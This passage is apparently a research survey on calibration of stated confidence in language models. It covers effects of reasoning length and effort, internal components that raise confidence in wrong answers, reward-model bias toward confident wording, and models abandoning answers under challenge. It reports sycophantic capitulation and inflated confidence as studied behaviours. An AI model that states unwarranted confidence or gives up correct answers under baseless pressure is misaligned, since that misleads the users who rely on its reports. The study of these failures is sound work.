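In most tests, reasoning models state their confidence more accurately after a few hundred tokens of thought than after none. Beyond that, higher effort settings usually bring little improvement, and on obscure facts they can make overconfidence worse. Stated confidence is also more accurate when a model considers alternatives in its chain of thought than when it argues straight towards an answer.

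### Stopping a chain of thought partway

Yoon and colleagues measured how confidence changes within a single chain of thought. They cut each complete chain at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%. At each cut, they inserted text that ended the reasoning and made the model give an answer and a confidence. They again used the factual questions of TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where accuracy changes little even when the chain stops early.

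One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered Cleisthenes at every cut, but its confidence rose after it wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again once it ruled him out.

All four reasoning models in this test became better calibrated as their reasoning chains progressed, although the trend in Qwen3's expected calibration error (ECE) was not statistically significant. For R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 with no chain to 0.042 with the full chain, and AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782. Accuracy rose only from 70% to 73%. The chat models showed no steady improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning.

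When researchers interrupt a model partway through its reasoning, it may state a different confidence than it would after choosing to reason briefly. But *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a related pattern without forcing early answers. On two sets of mathematics problems and on MMLU, confidence signals along the reasoning chain separated right from wrong solutions best near the end of the chain.

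### Before and after solving in two 2026 models

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question, with instructions not to try solving it. It then worked through the question step by step. Finally, it saw the question again with its own answer and stated the probability that the answer was right.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
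|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Both models judged their performance on mathematics problems better after attempting them. Claude's estimates beforehand did not distinguish at all between problems it would solve and those it wouldn't, but its estimates afterwards did so fairly well. On trivia, expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated, while Claude got worse both at calibration and at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Working through a problem therefore does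 not reliably improve a model's judgement of its answer.

Confidence stated before thinking is not fully comparable with confidence stated afterwards. *CALIBER* points out that the first concerns whether the model can solve the question, while the second concerns whether one particular answer is right, so a model could estimate both correctly and still give different numbers. Kale also did not vary the length of the reasoning, so the results compare some reasoning with none.

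Reasoning made almost no difference to the stated confidence of EF-32B, a model specialized for forecasting events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced the model to answer without a chain of thought and found that its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test questions. Yet the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on only 67% of those questions. This suggests that the model's stated confidence depended more on the question than on the answer it gave.

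### Alternatives, hedges and sheer length

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a reasoning chain improve calibration by having GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then giving the edited chains back to R1-Distill-Qwen. One edit removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed backtracking and alternatives, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the original after both edits.

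| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

When its chain of thought contained only a direct argument, without alternatives or backtracking, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no chain at all. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than with no chain.

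With the hedges removed, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time on TriviaQA. Its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%. Its confidence was too high overall, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The hedging phrases seem to lower the stated confidence without helping the model identify its mistakes.

This experiment doesn't fully separate style from length, because removing the detours also shortens the chain. In one published example, about the Danish Order of the Elephant, the edit reduced five paragraphs to four sentences. In a second test, Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to the end of finished chains, which made the models continue. The extra length alone did not reliably improve calibration, though this test only covers length added after a model had finished thinking.

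All three chat models tested also improved when given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate, with lower ECE and higher AUROC on both sets of questions. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029. Part of that drop reflects a weak baseline, since GLM-4's ECE was already 0.084 under the study's standard prompt.

### Low, medium and high effort

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they think before answering. Raising it can change both confidence and accuracy, and the effect on the overconfidence gap is the difference between the two changes:

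$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

When an overconfident model's confidence rises by 5 points, its calibration improves if its accuracy rises by 10 points but worsens if its accuracy stays the same.

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more effort improved calibration on one benchmark and worsened it on another. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%, averaged over the two models. If those figures are percentage points and all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. On StrategyQA, neither changed much.

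In the study by Mei and colleagues, calibration averaged over all five benchmarks improved with reasoning effort. Their conclusion that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident fits the SimpleQA results better than it fits the study as a whole.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117 in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), but raising it to high brought no further improvement (0.121). The test has 200 multiple-choice questions, and a quarter of them ask for things the model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the gain may not be entirely in calibration.

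In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. With each estimate, the model gave a 95% interval instead of a probability. Such an interval should contain the true value 95 times out of 100.

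The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. Pooled across the models, effort had no statistically significant effect on this share (p = 0.25), although higher effort did widen the intervals relative to the estimates. Two chat models were similarly overconfident. Model size mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

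Missing answers complicate the comparison between effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token budget before giving a usable answer on 89% of the questions. The questions it did answer were probably easier.

### Over-reasoning about scientific evidence

The strongest claim that long reasoning damages calibration comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with how confident the scientists are in them. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and had models guess whether each was low, medium, high or very high. They did the same with official classifications of cancer hazards. The study counts a model as overconfident if its guesses are higher, on average, than the labels the experts assigned.

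Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On cancer hazards, it rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget.

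However, this tests how well a model judges climate scientists' confidence, not whether it knows when it is right. A model that labels a statement "very high" might give its own guess only a 40% chance of being correct, but it was not asked for that estimate. The results do show that extra reasoning can push a model towards overrating scientific evidence, which is a related but different fault.

Access to a search engine helped far more than reasoning did, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the gain to better evidence. But the IPCC reports are public and print each label directly after its statement, so the model may just have looked up the answers.

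### Problems with many valid answers

Longer reasoning lowers confidence in some tasks. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find every solution to problems that have many. One task was to list all conflict-free course timetables, and the other was to list all subsets of a list of integers that add up to a target. After answering, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared that with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model had found.

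One study compared three chat models that wrote short chains of thought with three reasoning models that wrote long ones. On a timetabling task with many valid solutions, the short-chain models were often nearly certain after finding only a small share of them, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78%. Long chains lowered ECE by at least 18 points and brought OpenAI's o4-mini below 10%, but the two open reasoning models stayed above 56%. Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables even with a long chain. These ECEs are not comparable with those for single answers, because a model that lists five correct solutions out of a possible 100 scores only 5% on recall.

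Longer reasoning chains were associated with lower confidence, but this alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers confidence, since harder problems also tend to produce longer chains. A more direct test stopped the models' reasoning after a set number of rounds of reflection. With more rounds, the models found more solutions and stated lower confidence. As the number of solutions per problem increased, confidence fell in the long-chain models but stayed high in the short-chain ones.

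### Do models talk themselves into certainty?

One explanation for overconfidence is that a model settles on an answer early and then treats its own supporting text as evidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. In their model, the first idea is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the chain never abandons it. Accuracy is then fixed at $1-\varepsilon$, however long the chain. Each new step agrees with the ones before it, so confidence $c(B)$ rises with the reasoning budget $B$, and so does the gap:

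$$\text{gap}(B) = c(B) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

The paper's own experiment doesn't support the idea. On 47 trick questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, had an overconfidence gap of 49 points when it answered directly and about 25 points when told to reason at greatest length, which was the smallest gap of all. The reported calibration errors also cannot be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot be smaller than the absolute gap, but the paper reports an ECE of 0.015 alongside a gap of 0.245.

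The evidence of lock-in is better for token-probability confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. The more often a reasoning chain mentioned the eventual answer, the more probable that answer became, even when it was wrong. When a model reasoned and answered again with its earlier answer still in its context, the probability rose to almost 100% after a single round. But an answer's token probability is bound to be high once the answer is already in the text, and stated confidence does not necessarily rise with it.

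The most direct evidence on stated confidence comes from questions that the models tested by Mei and colleagues got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both models became more confident while still answering incorrectly.

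*Read Your Own Mind* found the opposite when comparing some reasoning with none. The researchers tested R1-Distill-Qwen on 270 questions, cutting its reasoning off at a token budget or adding "Wait" to prolong it. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the remaining errors may have been on harder questions. On factual questions, though, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

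A rival explanation is that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate only when it produces new candidate answers. A plausible alternative is a reason for lower confidence, even if the model keeps its first answer. When the model can't produce any more alternatives, further text mostly repeats the argument for its current answer. This would explain why reasoning chains without alternatives calibrated the model no better than having no chain, and why adding "Wait" to finished chains had so little effect.

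*Read Your Own Mind* offers some support for the idea that a model's stated confidence summarizes the alternatives considered in its chain of thought. A second model that read only the chain of thought could reconstruct much the same confidence. But chains also contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about this", and the second model may have relied on those.

On factual questions, calibration and discrimination improved with almost no gain in accuracy, which doesn't fit a stricter version in which confidence improves only when the final answer does. Lock-in also doesn't work as a general account, because it predicts that confidence in wrong answers will rise from the start and doesn't explain the wider intervals in Hobor and colleagues' study.

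The two explanations may describe different stages of reasoning, where considering alternatives makes confidence more accurate early on and repetition inflates it later. The evidence for the later stage is limited, mainly to the rises of 7 and 2 points in two models from early 2025. Neither Kale nor ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a model released in 2026.

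## What inside the model and its training inflates the number?

A model's stated confidence seems to come from internal processes partly separate from those that carry information about whether its answer is right. Preference tuning, which trains a model to give responses people prefer, can then raise that stated confidence. The most detailed evidence comes from small chat models, and researchers have replicated only some of the findings in reasoning models.

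To look inside a model, researchers record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed pattern of activations, called a direction, while ablation overwrites some activations.

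*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much information about correctness a model's stated confidence can omit. Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on almost 98% of the full set. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance. Probes on its activations scored 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token, though they had the advantage of being fitted on 2,000 other questions with known answers.

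### Ten components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two chat models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model first answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

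The researchers first needed a measure of confidence that changes smoothly when the activations change. They used the raw scores $z_c$ that the model assigns to possible confidence figures just before writing one, and subtracted the average for a set of low figures $L$ (0 to 30) from the average for a set of high figures $H$ (70 to 99):

$$T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

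Next, they took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one, changing nothing else. They kept the cases where this swap sharply lowered $T$, meaning that the model had more confidence in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference in $T$ between the two versions, and added up the contributions for each component. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at a single token. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $T$. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same for all three question sets.

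Finally, Zhao and colleagues intervened on the top ten components while the model rated its confidence. For steering, they subtracted the average difference in activations between the two versions of the conversation, multiplied by a chosen strength. For ablation, they replaced the activations with an average from the versions containing the correct answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after.

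| Model and questions | No change | Steering, 0.5 | Steering, 0.6 | Steering, 0.8 | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.374 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.245 |
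| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.166 |

Steering usually worked best at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6. At higher strengths, Qwen's calibration got worse again on all three sets. Ablation was less predictable. It nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error on PopQA but hardly changed it on MMLU.

Stronger steering can also do damage that ECE does not measure. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Confidence probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC. They suggest that strong steering may disrupt other, useful parts of the confidence computation, or that an average direction may not fit individual answers well.

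Platt scaling is simpler and often works as well as these interventions. It fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy without changing the model, and it reduced ECE to 0.008 for Llama on PopQA and 0.016 for Qwen on NQOpen. The interventions are more useful as evidence that these components help cause the overconfidence than as a fix.

The components appear to raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, and don't seem to detect errors. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with a different but equally plausible wrong answer lowered $T$ by 7.7, compared with 8.5 for the correct answer, and the same ten components ranked highest. They overlap little with the components that retrieve the fact itself, sharing about three of the top ten.

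However, the researchers chose cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the same method produced a completely different top ten. So one part of the mechanism behind stated confidence is insensitive to correctness, but other parts may respond to it. The pattern held in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, but the study included no reasoning models.

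### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared accuracy and stated confidence directly. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state when told not to solve the problem. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between the directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ measures how far they agree:

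$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet had chat training. Activations that predict a higher chance of success therefore do little to raise the stated number.

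Two signals can overlap even if a single pair of their directions is at right angles, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer, so the two signals are largely but not completely separate.

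They conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to express it. To test this, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides related evidence. Calibration training reduced Llama-3-8B's overconfidence gap from 52 points to 4.5, mainly by changing how the late layers turn activations into a confidence figure.

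Miao and Ungar also describe a "reasoning contamination effect", but it provides little evidence about reasoning models. The cosine between confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. The combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and the researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the difference reflects the instruction to solve the problem, not the effect of a chain of thought. Steering directions from the base models also changed stated confidence in the chat versions, but the study did not test reasoning models.

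### Confidence as readiness to commit

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, forms a confidence signal at the line break right after its answer, before it has processed any request for a rating, and retrieves the signal later. When they replaced the activations at that point with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

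The activations after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%, so the signal was not just a copy of those probabilities. Most of the findings also held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, but erasing the signal at the line break had little effect there, apparently because the chain of thought contained other copies of it.

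*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that internal confidence affects what a model does. Gemma 3 27B could answer a multiple-choice question or abstain, and it abstained 28% of the time without steering. Steering it towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes.

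The steering direction in that experiment came from token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence causes abstention. Stated confidence did help predict abstention in all four chat models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. However, it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* extends this result to four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer and chain of thought again and decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The study compared how well the earlier rating predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness:

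$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

This pattern could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its confidence will predict abstention better than correctness. For the chat models, the study checked this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49). This check is weaker for reasoning models, whose token probabilities are harder to interpret. Their confidence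 ratings and decisions also followed the same chain of thought, so its tone may have influenced both.

Probes in Gemma 4 31B, with its chain of thought switched off, gave similar results. Just after the model answered, and before it had seen the option to abstain, the probes predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

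### Confidence and backtracking in reasoning models

Each time a reasoning model reaches an answer in its chain of thought, it faces a similar decision about whether to stop or keep checking. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines these decisions in the 32-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping, but about 87% of the chains contained only one distinct answer.

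Each time the model proposed an answer, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities. The correlation between this confidence and whether the model stopped at that answer was only 0.15 across all chains and 0.22 within a chain. Because most proposed answers are not final, the correlation across all chains could not have exceeded 0.59, but 0.15 is still weak. These correlations measure how well confidence tracked the model's commitment to an answer, not whether the answer was correct.

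Cheng and colleagues extracted a direction from the activations by subtracting the average at low-confidence proposals from the average at high-confidence ones. On a test set with equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, position along this direction correlated with stopping more strongly than stated confidence did in Olmo 3 (0.49 versus 0.33) and Qwen3 (0.64 versus 0.26). In R1-Distill-Qwen, position along the direction had zero correlation with stopping.

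Steering along the confidence direction changed both stated confidence and the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar. Steering along a direction based on stopping also changed that probability but hardly changed stated confidence. Steering continuously towards high confidence after an early proposal removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

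High confidence too early can reduce accuracy, though. Steering Olmo 3 from the start of its reasoning lowered its accuracy on AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

These experiments show that changing internal confidence can change how much a reasoning model checks its work, but not that the model normally relies on this direction when deciding to stop. Some chains ended with remarks about how much time the model had spent, without any sign of confidence in the answer. The study also didn't look for the components that Zhao and colleagues found, so it is still unknown whether reasoning models have similar ones.

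### How preference tuning rewards high confidence

In one common form of preference tuning, developers first train a reward model to score responses. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, one that people chose, $y_c$, and one that they rejected, $y_r$. Training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on which response people chose. If confident wording was more common in the chosen responses, the reward model could learn to favour it whether or not the answer was right. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

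Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They made two copies of each response, adding a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for responses that people had rejected. Preference-tuned chat models also stated high confidence more often than their earlier versions.

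To see whether the bias affects calibration, the researchers trained several versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives the ECE of each version's stated confidence when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Questions | Before preference tuning | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with confidence requests | Confidence requests and corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
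| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |

Ordinary tuning improved calibration on four of the six sets, partly because accuracy rose. But the training prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had few stated confidence levels to reward. When some prompts did ask for it, calibration on five of the six sets became worse than it was before tuning, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 on all six.

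The last two columns give the clearest evidence because those versions differ only in the reward model. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. ECE fell on every set, so the ordinary reward model had contributed to the miscalibration.

All of these results come from chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reasoning models usually go through further reinforcement learning, which often rewards right answers regardless of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues did not test whether the bias from preference tuning survives this extra training.

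## How much should a challenge change a confident answer, and how much does it?

A challenge should change an answer only to the extent that it provides evidence the answer is wrong. In the most detailed experiment, language models gave opposing advice more than twice the weight it deserved, but they were also more likely to keep an answer when shown that they had given it. Most of the models were chat models, and tests on newer models have reproduced only parts of the result.

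### What Bayes' rule requires

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model has confidence $c$ in the one it gave. A source that is right with probability $r$ then names the other answer. If the model is right, the source must be wrong, which has probability $1-r$. If the model is wrong, the source must be right, which has probability $r$. Bayes' rule combines these into the confidence the model should have afterwards:

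$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)r}$$

If a model is 90% confident in an answer and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, and it should keep its answer. If it starts at 60%, the same disagreement should lower its confidence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, and it should switch. The model should switch whenever the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

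The formula assumes that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both learned from the same data, they may share mistakes. In that case, disagreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies when the source is less reliable than the model, and stronger evidence when the source is more reliable.

The starting confidence also has to be calibrated. If a model's "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time, it should start from 60% and switch. An overconfident model would therefore be too hard to correct even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

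By this standard, a change can be justified even when the new answer is wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence can support a wrong answer and a baseless claim can turn out to be true. A model that is 60% confident in a right answer and gives it up because a 95%-accurate source disagrees has made no error of judgement. Flip rates still include that change as a capitulation, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the challenge contained.

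### What "Are you sure?" is worth

A bare question names no alternative and gives no reason. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often the user asks it after a wrong answer than after a right one. If $\lambda$ is that ratio, then

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer right})}, \qquad \frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

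If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, $\lambda$ is 1 and confidence should not change. A user who knows something about the subject might ask after 30% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones, so $\lambda$ is 3 and confidence should fall from 90% to 75%. Only a $\lambda$ above 9 would justify giving up an answer held at 90%.

Repeating a question gives no evidence that the answer is wrong if the user would have repeated it whatever the model replied, but it can give some if the user has read the model's explanation and still has doubts. When a researcher's script challenges every answer, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be challenged, so the true likelihood ratio is 1. The model may have no way to detect this, so a small drop in confidence is reasonable.

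A question that carries no evidence can also improve an answer by prompting the model to check its work. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that one model reworked arithmetic problems under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without any written work. The first model's new calculation justified its change of answer.

### The two-turn experiment

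Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared how models react to advice with how they should react under Bayes' rule. They mainly asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma 3 12B, the chat model they studied most closely, got about 76% of these questions right.

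In the first turn, the model chose one of two options. The researchers computed its confidence from the token probabilities of the two option letters, rescaled to match its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. In the second turn, the model saw the question again, along with advice attributed to another language model, and gave a final answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and its accuracy.

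The experiment varied whether the model saw its own first answer or only "xx" in its place, and whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. It also varied the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in 10-point steps. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

Researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it by leaving that answer out of the second prompt, because the model has no other record of it. They couldn't run this version of the experiment on people, who remember what they chose.

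The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident an ideal observer would be in the model's first answer, given the model's first-turn confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. They compared this with the model's actual final confidence in that answer, whether or not it had switched answers.

### Sticking to a visible answer

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed its answer. Its confidence in that condition was 21 points higher than the ideal observer's, but the difference was almost zero when the first answer was hidden. The second prompt contained no new information about the city, so the extra confidence came from the earlier choice being visible. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias.

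Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this bias. To see whether the model was simply copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and presented a wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw the answer it had actually given. To see whether text in the prompt was overriding the model's memory, they invented cities and supplied all the latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, and the model changed its mind in 17.2% of trials when its answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

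The bias depended on the first answer appearing to be the model's own. It disappeared only when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

However, a reasoning model sometimes has good reason to favour a visible answer. Its first answer may be the result of thousands of tokens of work that the second prompt leaves out. If the model doesn't repeat that work, the earlier answer is evidence that deserves some weight.

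### Overreacting to disagreement

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 85.0% of trials when the adviser disagreed and the model's own answer was hidden. Many of these changes were justified, because some advisers were supposedly right 90% or 100% of the time. The clearest sign of overreaction is the confidence level at which the model became more likely to keep its answer than to switch.

Under Bayes' rule, the confidence at which a model is as likely to keep its answer as change it when an adviser disagrees should equal the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues found that for Gemma this level was 0.77 with a 50%-accurate adviser, 0.92 with a 60%-accurate one and 0.96 with a 70%-accurate one. Gemma therefore treated the advisers as far more reliable than the prompt said they were, including the 50%-accurate one, even though the prompt said that 50% was chance. Gemma should keep an answer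 it holds with 90% confidence when a 70%-accurate adviser disagrees, but it usually changed such answers.

The researchers also divided each observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule called for. A ratio of 1 means the model gave the advice the right weight. With the first answer hidden, the average ratios were:

| Model | Opposing advice | Agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|
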